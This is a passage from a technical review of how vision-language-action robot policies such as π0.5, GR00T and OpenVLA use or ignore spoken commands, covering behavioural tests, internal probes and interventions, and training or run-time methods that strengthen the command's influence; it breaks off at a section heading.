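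A robot can also refuse too readily. *VLN-NF* (2026) describes robots that search buildings for an object that may not be there. Because the robot sees only part of the building at a time, it must explore before concluding that the object is missing. Simply adding a "not found" action could make it give up too early. A fair test of the fifth mark therefore includes valid commands, so that a robot cannot pass by refusing everything.

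### Four robots and four tests

At the table from the earlier example, the robot learned to fetch the soup from the right. The sauce stands on the left, as it did in the other layouts where the robot learned to fetch the sauce. This training could have produced any of four idealised robots.

- The scene follower goes to where the soup stood at this table, whatever the command.
- The place retriever recognises which object a command names, in any wording, and goes to where that object stood in training.
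- The phrase matcher has a stored movement for each sentence from training and does nothing when a sentence is unfamiliar.
- The grounded robot finds the named object in the present scene.

The table gives the place each robot would reach for and the object it would find there.

| Test | Scene follower | Place retriever | Phrase matcher | Grounded robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Right, soup | No reach | No reach | No reach |
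| Other object: ask for the sauce in familiar words | Right, soup | Left, sauce | Left, sauce | Left, sauce |
| Moved object: put the soup at the back and milk in its old place, then ask for the soup | Right, milk | Right, milk | Right, milk | Back, soup |
| Paraphrase: ask for "the tin of broth" with the soup in its usual place | Right, soup | Right, soup | No reach | Right, soup |

Each test separates some of the robots and leaves others looking alike.

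| Pair of robots | Tests that separate them |
|---|---|
| Scene follower and place retriever | No instruction, other object |
| Scene follower and phrase matcher | No instruction, other object, paraphrase |
| Scene follower and grounded robot | No instruction, other object, moved object |
| Place retriever and phrase matcher | Paraphrase |
| Place retriever and grounded robot | Moved object |
| Phrase matcher and grounded robot | Moved object, paraphrase |

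No single test in the table separates all six pairs, but the last three together do. A high score on paraphrases is especially easy to misread, because the scene follower gets one without using any of the command's words.

A tester could also repeat the earlier test, in which the sauce moves to the back and milk takes its place, but ask for the sauce in unfamiliar words. The phrase matcher would stay still, while the other three robots would each reach for a different object. This combined test is efficient, but a real robot's failure would be harder to interpret. If the arm stays still, the robot may not recognize the phrase, or it may be unable to reach the back of the table. The separate tests help tell these causes apart.

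Real policies also mix these strategies, as π0.5 does, so the results should show how often the robot reached for each place.

### Objections to the tests

People do not take every command literally. If somebody asks for the white bowl and there is only a black one, a sensible helper may hand over the black one or ask whether it will do. Some of ICBench's false colours are therefore poor tests, because the original task may be the best available response. The usual task is also a reasonable guess when there is no instruction, so the first row of the decision table does not help distinguish a scene follower from a grounded robot with a sensible default.

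An impossible command such as "put the soup in the basket and leave it on the table" makes a better test because it has no obvious substitute. π0.5's near-normal success rate with self-contradictory instructions is therefore harder to excuse than its success with a wrongly described bowl. The objection doesn't affect the test that asks for a different object, because when somebody clearly asks for the sauce and it is within reach, context gives the robot no reason to bring the soup.

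A robot may also understand a command but fail to carry it out, for example by dropping the bottle. The decision table therefore records the first object the robot reaches for. The contact rates of Fang and colleagues and the intent scores of Guo and colleagues serve the same purpose, though where the gripper first closes is usually better evidence than contact.

A robot's first reach does not always show whether it distinguished one command from another. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" begin with the same grasp, so the tester has to record where the arm carries the bowl. "Push the block" and "pick up the block" involve the same object, so only the action shows whether the robot distinguished the verbs. As in Hou and colleagues' paired trials, the tester should also check that the robot can perform the movement when the command is familiar.

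Grounding may come in degrees, and a policy may ground some kinds of words but not others. Researchers should therefore report separate scores for objects, colours, positions, actions and destinations, which are more informative than a single score for grounding. For example, GR00T N1.6's scores for positions and colours average 52.5 per cent, which looks like random guessing, although neither score does on its own.

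The most philosophical objection is that a large enough collection of shortcuts might amount to understanding. Block would disagree because he thinks intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues in reply that the lack of intelligence in Block's conversation machine shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. The working definition of grounding does not settle this dispute. A robot with the correct movement stored for every command and scene would pass all the tests, and its users could rely on it as much as on any other robot that passed.

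The objection doesn't change the tests, but it shows why testers should choose cases at random from a large set. Suppose a robot's stored movements cover half of all combinations of command and layout, and it fails on the rest. Its chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If its developers know the ten tests in advance, they can add those ten movements to the table, and the robot will pass all ten.

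## What happens to the command inside the model

Behavioural tests can show that a robot did not act on a command, but not where in the model the command stopped having an effect. Suppose a robot is asked for the sauce at the table where it learned to fetch the soup. The policy's internal state may end up the same as it would have been for the soup. The state may instead differ between the two requests, without that difference ever being used to choose a movement. Or the request may influence the arm to move towards the sauce but be outweighed by the familiar scene or a memorised movement. The distinction matters for repairing the policy, because amplifying the command's influence cannot help if the internal state is the same for both requests.

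### What a probe, an attention map and an intervention can prove

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a policy's internal states, for instance to name the object in the command. If it succeeds on new states, the information is easy to extract from them, but the policy may not use it. Grant and colleagues give an example from a late layer of π0.5's action expert, where 1,024 numbers describe each token. They picked the 20 numbers that did most to distinguish four tasks, using a classifier that was right 72 per cent of the time, and overwrote them with values from another task. The robot still completed its own task every time in three of five task pairs, and 67 per cent of the time in a fourth, so the 20 numbers did not determine the task. Overwriting all 1,024 numbers reduced success to zero in four of the five pairs.

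A probe with many adjustable weights can also learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the policy. Researchers usually check for this by retraining the probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the policy.

Attention shows where a model reads, but not necessarily what it acts on. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tracked the attention of π0.5 during a two-step task, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. The attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed. A policy following the instruction would show this shift, but so would one that recognised the task from the scene alone.

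To show what drives the action, researchers have to alter part of the computation and observe what the robot does. Gerigk and colleagues did this with their attention knockout, and *Seeing Is Not Reaching* did it by masking two routes. Such interventions can also mislead, because they may put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and because a robot that fails without some component may have needed it for something unrelated to the command.

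### The name of the object survives

Jiang and colleagues looked for the command inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two of the policies that had kept fetching the original object when asked for another. They paired each of the ten scenes in LIBERO's Object suite with six requests, giving 60 cases, and built 36 more on a real arm. They averaged the internal states of the instruction's tokens in each case and trained a probe to identify the requested object from these averages. The probe was almost perfectly accurate for both policies, before and after fine-tuning, so the internal states still contained the request.

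This result is weaker than it sounds, because every instruction had the same wording apart from the object's name, and the average included the name's tokens. A probe given only the words of the instruction would have done just as well. Success was therefore to be expected, though a failure to recover the name would have been informative. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on the need for controls but report no test with arbitrary labels.

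Their second probe could identify the scene from the same instruction tokens almost as accurately as it identified the object. Because all the scenes shared one sentence pattern and most objects appeared in several scenes, much of the information about the scene must have come from the picture. The policy's representation of the words therefore already contains information about the scene by the time the policy computes a movement.

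A probe can also report the goal a command mentions when the robot is pursuing no goal. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) trained a probe to predict which of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite the original OpenVLA would carry out. They then gave OpenVLA prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". The robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials and stalled in the other 25. A monitor based on the probe raised an alarm in all 120 trials, so it did no better than a rule that flags any command containing the word "not".

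Jiang and colleagues also examined whether the command affected the movement as it took shape. They applied each policy's output layer to its intermediate states, which converts an unfinished computation into a provisional movement. Replacing the object's name with something absent from the scene generally changed these movements least. Naming another visible object changed them more, and a random sentence changed them most. The same order held in all four policies, although they analysed only one recorded run of each. The measure gives only the size of a change, not its direction, so a provisional movement could change greatly without turning towards the requested object.

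### How much of the instruction reaches the movement

To estimate the instruction's influence, Jiang and colleagues traced what the action tokens draw from each part of the input.

1. For every action token and every input token, multiply the attention weight by the content that passes between them.
2. Add up these contributions over all layers and attention heads, which gives one vector per pair of tokens.
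3. Take the length of each vector and divide it by the total for all the input tokens.
4. Add the results for the instruction, the pictures and the robot's joint positions separately.

The instruction's share came out as follows.

| Setting | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 25.6–27.9% | 18.5–23.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | About 1.7% | About 12% |
| Real arm | 9.7% | 13.5% |

Jiang and colleagues describe this contribution as weak, but a policy that obeyed every command might still draw most of its information from the cameras. Choosing one of six objects takes at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, while steering a hand to it takes detailed visual information throughout the movement.

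The measure also assigns each contribution to the last token the information passes through before reaching the action, wherever the information started. Shi and colleagues' results suggest this matters a great deal for π0.5. They blocked attention between parts of the model in every layer and ran 200 trials per suite. The model first combines the pictures with the text, and the action tokens then attend to the result. The table gives success rates.

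| What they blocked in π0.5 | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Actions reading the text | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| Pictures and text combining | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Both of these | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
| Actions reading the pictures | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the Goal suite, which requires the instruction, π0.5 still succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time when the action tokens could not attend to the text, so the command must have reached them through image tokens that had already absorbed it. When Shi and colleagues kept the command out of the image tokens but let the action tokens attend to the text, success fell to 11.5 per cent, about what a policy could achieve without any instruction. Jiang and colleagues' measure would count the effect of a command that travels through the image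 tokens as an effect of the images, so their figures are a poor guide to how much the command matters in π0.5.

On the Long suite, by contrast, text that had not combined with the picture was evidently worse for the robot than no text. With the pictures and text kept apart, π0.5 failed every trial when the actions could read the text and succeeded in 71.5 per cent when they could not. This resembles the effect of the direct pathway in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, which drew the arm away from the named object. The drop to 39 per cent on Long, when the actions could not read the text, probably had less to do with the command. Blocking only the instruction's own words lowered success by 1.3 points on average, which suggests that the special markers before and after them mattered more.

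The original OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every trial in all four suites when its actions had no access to the text. The block also covered the fixed question that surrounds the command in OpenVLA's prompt, so the failures do not show that the policy needed the command's content. Shi and colleagues say that blocking a pathway tests only whether it is necessary under that intervention.

Jiang and colleagues also show an example in which π0.5's visual attention stayed on the tomato sauce after the request changed to barbecue sauce, and the arm took the tomato sauce. This example may not be typical, because barbecue sauce was one of the objects whose names failed to guide π0.5's attention in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

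### From grouping by object to grouping by scene

Fine-tuning may change how prominent the object's name is inside the model, even if it leaves the name intact. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 60 LIBERO cases with UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional data onto two dimensions, generally placing similar items close together. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's instruction states clustered by requested object in each layer they plotted. Afterwards, the states still clustered by object in the first layer, but they clustered by scene in the middle layers. In the last layer they were more scattered, with some grouping by object.

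Maps of this kind can distort distances, so the researchers added a numerical test. They broke the states into 12 components shared by the policy before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain:

variation explained by scene and object together − variation explained by object alone

For example, if the two together explained 90 per cent of a component and the object alone explained 30 per cent, the scene's own share would be 60 per cent. The object's own share is calculated the same way, with the roles reversed. In every layer analysed from the second onwards, the scene's share grew and the object's shrank in all 12 components. GR00T N1.7 showed a similar shift.

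The grouping of states by scene fits the robots' behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues state that it does not establish a cause. A policy may group its states by scene because the scene helps it aim, and still use the command to choose the object. A useful comparison would be a policy that had learned to follow different commands in the same scenes. If its states also grouped by scene, the grouping could not explain why the other robots fail to follow commands.

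According to the paper's appendix, the LIBERO versions of these policies were fine-tuned on the full benchmark, so even training on the Goal suite evidently did not prevent the shift. This also counts against one possible reason why Jiang and colleagues' π0.5 followed the scene so much more often than the version in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, which is that their model had trained only on the Object suite.

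Shi and colleagues independently found that training on robot data changed π0.5's representation of text more than its representation of pictures. In OpenVLA, the representation of pictures changed more. If these changes are harmful, the harm may therefore differ between models.

Sparse autoencoders give a finer breakdown. They are small networks that re-express a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained them on several layers of π0.5 and OpenVLA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. In π0.5's backbone, each state was expressed using at most 100 of 2,048 features. The researchers then examined when each feature was active across the training demonstrations. A general feature switches on briefly in many different episodes, for example whenever the gripper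 grasps something, while a memorised one tends to stay on through long stretches of a few nearly identical episodes. The researchers labelled a random sample of features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

The large majority of features corresponded to memorised sequences from particular demonstrations. Fine-tuning on small robot datasets increased memorisation. Larger and more varied data, such as DROID, produced more general features, as did a training method that shields the backbone from changes caused by learning movements. These results support the idea that narrow fine-tuning teaches a policy whole episodes instead of reusable skills.

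But the number of memorised features does not show how much of the robot's behaviour they control. When Grant and colleagues removed single features from five VLAs, success did not change in 28 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Swann and colleagues also found general features whose strength they could adjust to change the robot's behaviour predictably across tasks and scenes. Grant and colleagues report that such features could even influence which object π0.5 chose on a real arm with an empty instruction.

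### Replaying one task in the scene of another

Grant and colleagues' main experiment, activation injection, replaces much more of the computation. It works as follows in π0.5.

1. Run the policy on task A until it succeeds, and record the internal states of the action expert at every time step.
2. Place the robot in the scene for task B and give it the instruction for task B.
3. At each time step, let the policy process the new pictures and instruction as usual, but overwrite the states of all 50 action tokens in two layers of the action expert with those recorded at the same step of task A.
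4. Let the network finish its computation, and execute the resulting movement.
5. Compare the movement with uninterrupted runs of both tasks. If its direction is closer to the run of task A, the recorded states have overridden the current scene and instruction.

| Policy | Episodes | Moved as in task A | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
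| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The movement percentages leave out near ties, where the result resembled both tasks about equally. Ties were rare for π0.5, but counting them lowers the figure to 77.9 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 39.5 per cent for X-VLA. GR00T's figure depends even more on the choice of measure. When the researchers compared the hand's velocity instead of the policy's action numbers, and counted ties, GR00T moved as in task A only 6.7 per cent of the time.

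Even in π0.5, "replay" is only an approximate description. When Grant and colleagues compared the shape of the whole path instead of the direction at each step, 87 per cent of 338 episodes were closer to task A. When they inserted the recorded states in random order, the robot still moved as in task A in 87 per cent of episodes, compared with 100 per cent in the correct order. The states therefore seem to carry a general pull towards one place more than a fixed sequence of movements.

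The effect depends on the content of the recording. Random states of the same magnitude disrupted the robot, but its behaviour resembled task A in only 45.5 per cent of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. The strength of the injection also mattered. When recorded states were mixed with current ones, the robot followed task A in 4 of 35 trials if the recorded states made up a quarter of the mixture, and in 34 of 35 if they made up half.

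The researchers tested a real arm running a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. They told it to put a soft toy in a bowl but inserted states recorded during block stacking, and the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they inserted states from the toy task into block-stacking runs, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. The arm never switched tasks when nothing was inserted, and it switched in one of 48 trials with random states.

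They then moved the object from task A by 10 to 15 centimetres and repeated the injection. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded spot, closed its gripper and released there. If another block was at that spot, the arm picked it up, and otherwise the gripper closed on nothing.

### What the replay says about ordinary operation

Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs fail when someone moves an object because they have learned movements tied to fixed coordinates. The injection experiment is weaker evidence for this than the figures make it appear. The researchers overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, after which the model only has to convert the final state into motor commands. Inserting recorded states that late is close to replaying the recorded commands themselves, and a robot replaying those commands would also return to the object's old position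 and close its gripper on air.

The result without the injection is more informative, because the arm went to the moved object. In ordinary operation, then, this policy was using its cameras to correct for a shift of 10 to 15 centimetres. π0.5's failures on larger shifts are evidence of memorised places, but that evidence comes from moving objects, not from injecting states.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how much the command controls the movement. The policy processed the instruction for task B normally before the researchers overwrote the result, so even a command that had full control up to that point would have lost it in the same way.

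The lower figures for SmolVLA and GR00T also do not show that their movements are better grounded. SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent is the average of two experiments. Injecting states into its action expert made the robot follow task A in 78.6 per cent of episodes. Injecting them into its backbone did so in 25.6 per cent, and the robot otherwise tended to stall. The procedure also replaced only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, but all of it in the other policies.

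### Lost, unused or overruled

A second experiment by Grant and colleagues intervenes in the backbone, where the command enters, so it bears more directly on the question. They replaced the instruction with the same number of filler words, which left the policy without a task. They then edited the states at those words' positions, either by copying in the states that the real instruction had produced or by adding the average difference between the two sets of states. The SmolVLA trials used the Object suite, and the other models' trials used the Goal suite. The table gives the number of trials in which the robot completed the chosen task.

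| Input | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler words | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler words, with the edit | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |

Random edits of the same size did not restore the task. So in four of the five policies, the backbone holds a representation of the command that can set the robot's goal. But the edit supplied a goal where there was none, so it did not have to compete with another instruction or with a scene that suggested a different one.

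In π0.5, the command is best described as overridden. The policy keeps the object's name, and masking the direct route from the words to the actions made the arm reach a moved object more often. An influence towards the right object was therefore present but weaker than a competing one. That experiment moved the objects and kept the original request, so this explanation is less certain when the scene stays the same and the request changes.

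GR00T also retains the requested object's name, and its backbone can set the goal when the scene does not determine it. When Jiang and colleagues asked for another object in a familiar scene, the request changed the provisional movements but rarely redirected the arm. Nobody has intervened on GR00T in that situation, so the command could be unused or overridden. The evidence comes from two versions of the model, with edits tested on N1.5 and probes on N1.7.

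SmolVLA seems to need the command to act at all, since it never succeeded when given filler words instead. Yet in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, it usually went to the familiar place in the scene when asked for a different object. If the versions in the two studies behave alike, the command makes SmolVLA move but doesn't determine where it goes.

OpenVLA-OFT comes closest to keeping the command without using it. A probe could identify the task from its internal states with at least 97.7 per cent accuracy by the eighth of its 32 layers, but an empty instruction hardly affected its success on the Object suite. It does use the command on the Goal suite, but Grant and colleagues' edits did not reproduce the command's effect, so it is unclear where in the network it does so.

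Srivastava and Aqlan traced the command through the layers of the original OpenVLA in the Goal suite. They swapped in states from a different instruction, one group of tokens at a time, and measured how far the first part of the movement shifted towards the other task, on a scale from 0 (no shift) to 1 (a complete shift).

| Where they swapped the states | Layer 8 | Layer 16 onwards |
|---|---|---|
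| Words that differed between the instructions | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.77 |

About halfway through the network, information about the command moves from the positions of the command's words to the end of the prompt. Editing the model's representation of those words at layer 8 made the robot carry out the other task instead of the one it was given in 12 of 18 trials. Similar fixed edits at layers 12 to 20 failed in all 158 trials, because the later parts of the movement could still use the unedited instruction.

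So the command does control OpenVLA in this scene, but the word "not" has no visible effect. A probe could detect "not" perfectly at layer 4 and with 76 per cent accuracy at layer 28. Yet the policy carried out the named task about as often when told not to (76 of 92 trials) as when asked to (81 of 92 matched trials). None of its ten fine-tuning instructions contained a negation, so predicting a movement had never required the word.

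For the world-action models FastWAM and LingBot-VA, the only internal evidence is changes in the provisional movements. These changes show that the command has some effect on the movements, but not whether it ever shifts them towards the requested object.

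## Methods that restore the command's influence

The repair depends on what is wrong inside the policy. When someone moves an object, the command still draws π0.5's arm towards it, but too weakly, so amplifying that effect may be enough. If the policy could succeed in training without using the command, engineers have to change the demonstrations or the training objective. Some researchers have instead used a separate model to interpret commands.

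### Changing the training data

The most direct remedy is to record several tasks in each scene, so that the robot can't infer the task from the image alone. In Xing and colleagues' two-camera experiment, adding a third object was enough to remove the shortcut. Hou and Zhao tried the idea with more tasks. They chose 16 of their 59 new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes, used a program to steer the arm through each one about 150 times, and fine-tuned π0.5 on various mixtures of new and original tasks. The table gives success on the new tasks in each mixture.

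| Tasks in the fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One new task | 3.75% | 90% |
| Five new tasks and one original | 0% | 28% |
| The same five new tasks and all 40 originals | 0% | 4% |
| Sixteen new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| The same sixteen and all 40 originals | 26.2% | 27.5% |

A policy trained on a single task can memorise it, as Hou and Zhao acknowledge, so the 90 per cent is not evidence of language understanding. They attribute the drop from 28 to 4 per cent to dilution, which is plausible because the new tasks' share fell from five in six to five in 45 while the number of training steps stayed the same.

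Hou and Zhao also conclude that VLAs have a fundamental difficulty with diverse instructions, but their experiment does not establish this. The policy trained on sixteen new tasks failed at those same tasks, so it had not learned them. Sixteen tasks are not too many for π0.5, which learned 16 tasks in one scene from 50 demonstrations each in Guo and colleagues' RoboFollow and completed them in 89 per cent of trials. Hou and Zhao's policy may have been limited by the scripted movements or by a fine-tuning method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Across all 59 new tasks, their best mixture raised success only from 21.4 to 22.8 per cent, and success on the original tasks fell from 93.8 to 89.5 per cent.

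Recording extra tasks is also expensive. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates them from existing recordings, mainly for robots that drive through buildings and parks.

1. A program splits each recording into basic commands such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on the robot's path.
2. At the points where one basic command gives way to another, a vision-language model proposes something else the robot could have done. It might suggest "turn right at the orange table" and pair it with the basic command "turn right".
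3. A small policy trained only on basic commands generates the matching movement.
4. The new instruction and movement join the training data as an alternative ending to the recording.

The same picture now appears with several instructions and several movements. With c for the basic command, v for the picture, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action, Glossop and colleagues justify the method with the bound

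I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v)

The left-hand side, the benefit of using the instruction, is large when the picture leaves the basic command uncertain and the instruction settles it. If three basic commands are equally likely at a junction and each instruction implies exactly one of them, the benefit is at least log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In the original recording, where each picture has one ending, the benefit could be zero.

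The generated labels are noisy. Eleven people checked 440 labels and judged about 70 per cent of the alternative instructions correct. Some of the generated endings would have led to a collision. Even so, on 27 navigation tasks in three real environments, the policy trained with the generated labels succeeded 27 percentage points more often than one trained without them, roughly double the rate.

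The researchers applied the same method to a robot arm. The success rate doubled when other objects on the table made several tasks possible, but the two policies did about equally well when the task was clear from the picture. This is the pattern to expect if the new labels weaken a scene shortcut. The labels may help less with an instruction shortcut, because an instruction like "turn right at the orange table" already includes the turn, and a policy could obey the word "right" without looking for the table.

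Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on much broader data, including recordings from many kinds of robot, videos of people, and failed or clumsy attempts. Each recording has labels for speed, quality and mistakes, so the policy can learn from a poor attempt and still produce a good one when asked.

The researchers also tested whether π0.7 would follow commands that conflicted with its training data. In that data, a robot clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and they asked for the reverse. In a second test, they asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although they had collected demonstrations only of moving it from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tests.

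The second test depended on a picture of the desired next state, which a separate image model with 14 billion parameters generated from the instruction. The motor policy therefore received the command partly as an image. This may help because a picture of food in the fridge shows the goal in the same form as the camera's view.

π0.7 differs from its predecessors in size, data and prompt, so it is harder to say which of these made the difference. In an experiment that isolated the variety of the data, removing the 20 per cent of robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new short tasks substantially more than removing a random 20 per cent. The short tasks tested new skills, such as wiping headphones, rather than commands that conflict with a familiar scene. Ai and colleagues caution that in a dataset this large they cannot always tell which tasks are really new.

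### Changing the training objective

Other methods keep the recordings and change what the policy learns from them. Gerigk and colleagues' task scrubbing, which makes the picture a less reliable sign of the task, is one example. LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, rewards movements that reveal which instruction the robot received. It aims to maximise the log-likelihood ratio

log [p(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

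The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The right-hand side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction from the picture and the movement than from the picture alone.

At a table where 95 per cent of demonstrations fetch the soup, a request for the sauce has a probability of 0.05 given the picture alone. If a movement to the left raises that to 0.9, the log ratio is log₂ (0.9 / 0.05), or 4.2 bits. If a movement to the right lowers it to 0.01, the log ratio is −2.3 bits. The objective therefore favours the movement that fits the request over the one that is usual at that table. But if every demonstration fetches the soup, a request for the soup has a probability of 1 with or without the movement, so the log ratio is zero. In theory, then, LangForce can only make better use of uncertainty that the scene already leaves about the request.

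In practice, the method approximates the ratio. It adds 64 trainable tokens, called queries, and the action module reads only these. During training, the model processes each example twice. In one pass the queries come before the instruction and can draw only on the picture, and in the other they come after it and can draw on both. The total loss is

0.7 × action loss with the instruction + 0.3 × action loss without it − 0.1 × log-likelihood ratio

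The robot later uses only the pass with the instruction, so the method does not slow it down.

The approximation is limited because Lian and colleagues calculate the ratio from the pass in which the queries depend only on the picture. Those queries cannot contain evidence about the instruction that the picture lacks, so some of the benefit may come from elsewhere, possibly from continued practice at predicting text. After robot training, the backbone trained with LangForce could still solve a mathematics problem, while the ordinary one produced gibberish.

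LangForce raised success from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent in SimplerEnv and from 47.8 to 52.6 per cent in RoboCasa. The queries alone accounted for 2.3 points of the SimplerEnv gain. The four SimplerEnv tasks involve different objects, so a higher score there does not show that the policy used the command to choose what to do. A test on a real arm is more informative because its training demonstrations, 100 for each of four vegetables, all used the same scene. Success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 trials, which is evidence against a scene shortcut. However, all four requests were in the training data, so the test does not show that the policy can handle new commands.

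BayesVLA, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, separates the two parts of the policy more strictly:

p(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a)

The first factor, the prior, gives the movements that are feasible in the scene. The second, the likelihood, scores how well each movement fits the command. Suppose the prior gives 0.7 to grasping the soup and 0.3 to grasping the sauce, and the command is to grasp the sauce. If the likelihood scores the two grasps at 0.02 and 0.9, the products are 0.014 and 0.27. Dividing each product by their sum gives grasping the sauce a probability of 95 per cent.

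The researchers first train the prior on pictures and movements without instructions, then freeze it while the language part learns to choose among its proposals. For grasping, they use an existing model that proposes many grasps on the objects in view. This approach addresses the scene shortcut by keeping alternatives to the usual movement available. It protects less against an instruction shortcut, because the language part could still choose whichever object is now where the requested object used to be.

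APT, the later method from Xu and colleagues, keeps the two stages but freezes nothing in the second. In the first stage, the action expert learns from pictures and movements while the backbone stays fixed. The researchers then insert new layers that bring in the instruction and train the whole policy together. The first stage deliberately teaches the shortcut policy, p(a | v). Xu and colleagues argue that an untrained action expert, which has to learn to move and to use language at the same time, drifts towards visual cues and damages the backbone's knowledge of language through the corrections it passes back. An expert that can already move mainly has to learn to use the instruction.

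APT also outperformed π0.5 on real robots in pick-and-place tests with unfamiliar objects, some of them also in unfamiliar containers or surroundings. It succeeded in 61 of 80 trials, compared with 36 for π0.5. With familiar objects, the two were nearly equal, at 29 and 27 of 30. In simulation, knowledge insulation, which blocks the action expert's corrections to the backbone, gave no clear benefit without the first training stage.

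Xu and colleagues also compared APT with LangForce and CaP-X on LIBERO-PRO, which either swaps the objects' positions or changes the command to name a different object. CaP-X uses a language model to write programs that call on learned robot skills. Success rates are averaged over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites.

| Method | Objects swapped | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.0% | 0.7% |
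| LangForce | 8.3% | 23.0% |
| CaP-X | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| APT, with the backbone also trained | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Of the four, only APT does better than π0.5 in both columns, and it still fails about two-thirds of the time. The second column may understate π0.5's performance. Chen and colleagues found that the benchmark's original code gave policies the old instruction in these tests. With the correct instruction, π0.5 scored 11 per cent on the Object suite, compared with 1 per cent here. This error cannot explain the higher scores of APT and LangForce, because a policy given the old instruction would seldom complete the new task.

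Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce does poorly with swapped objects because it relies too heavily on language. But LangForce and π0.5 are built on different models, so the difference may come from the underlying model.

### Amplifying the command at run time

Counterfactual action guidance, by Fang and colleagues, leaves the trained policy as it is. At each step it computes one movement with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

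a = a₀ + ω × (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the movement without the instruction, a₁ is the movement with it, and ω sets the strength. Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy.

Suppose the soup is on the right, the sauce is on the left, and positive numbers mean movement to the left. Without an instruction, the policy would move the hand 4 centimetres to the right, so a₀ = −4. A request for the sauce reduces this to 1 centimetre, so a₁ = −1. The hand still goes towards the soup, but the command has shifted the movement by +3. With ω = 1.5, the result is −4 + 1.5 × 3 = +0.5, and the hand starts to move towards the sauce. If the request had changed nothing, the difference would be zero and no value of ω would change the movement.

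The movement without an instruction can come from the same policy with the words removed, or from a second policy trained only on pictures. The table gives results on LIBERO-CF, the researchers' benchmark of new requests in familiar scenes. Each cell shows the success rate without guidance, then with guidance using the same policy, then with guidance using the second policy.

| Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed the usual task |
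|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% → 0.9% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 76.3% → 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% → 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 27.6% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% → 16.8% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 43.5% → 36.2% |

Guidance stopped the robot from doing the usual task far more often than it got the robot to do the requested one. For π0.5, the second version lowered the rate of the usual task by 24.7 points and raised the rate of the requested task by 8.5. On the real arm, it raised success by 17.2 points on average. The researchers had included one demonstration of each competing task for that test, or none if the task's object was unfamiliar.

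The effect of guidance depended on the number of such demonstrations, because guidance can bring out a skill that the familiar scene suppresses but cannot supply a missing one. With no demonstrations, guidance raised success at putting a cup on a plate from three to eight trials in ten, but the robot still failed every time at putting the cup in a basket. With one demonstration of each task, guidance raised success at the basket task from two to six trials in ten.

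Fang and colleagues also tried the usual method from image generation, which trains a single model to predict both with and without the instruction by randomly removing it during training. In one group of tasks, this lowered π0.5's success on the requested task from 24.4 to 3.7 per cent. Removing the instruction during training apparently taught the policy to depend on it even less.

The method addresses the scene shortcut, but it can worsen an instruction shortcut, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' test with the moved soup. Their Pathway-Separated Guidance is a better choice for that fault. Rewording the command, as Watts and Cui do, helps when a phrase is unfamiliar but does not show the robot where the object is. Guidance also increased the time needed to compute a movement on the real robot from 80 milliseconds to about 130, and the second policy roughly doubled the memory required.

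### Giving the interpretation to another model

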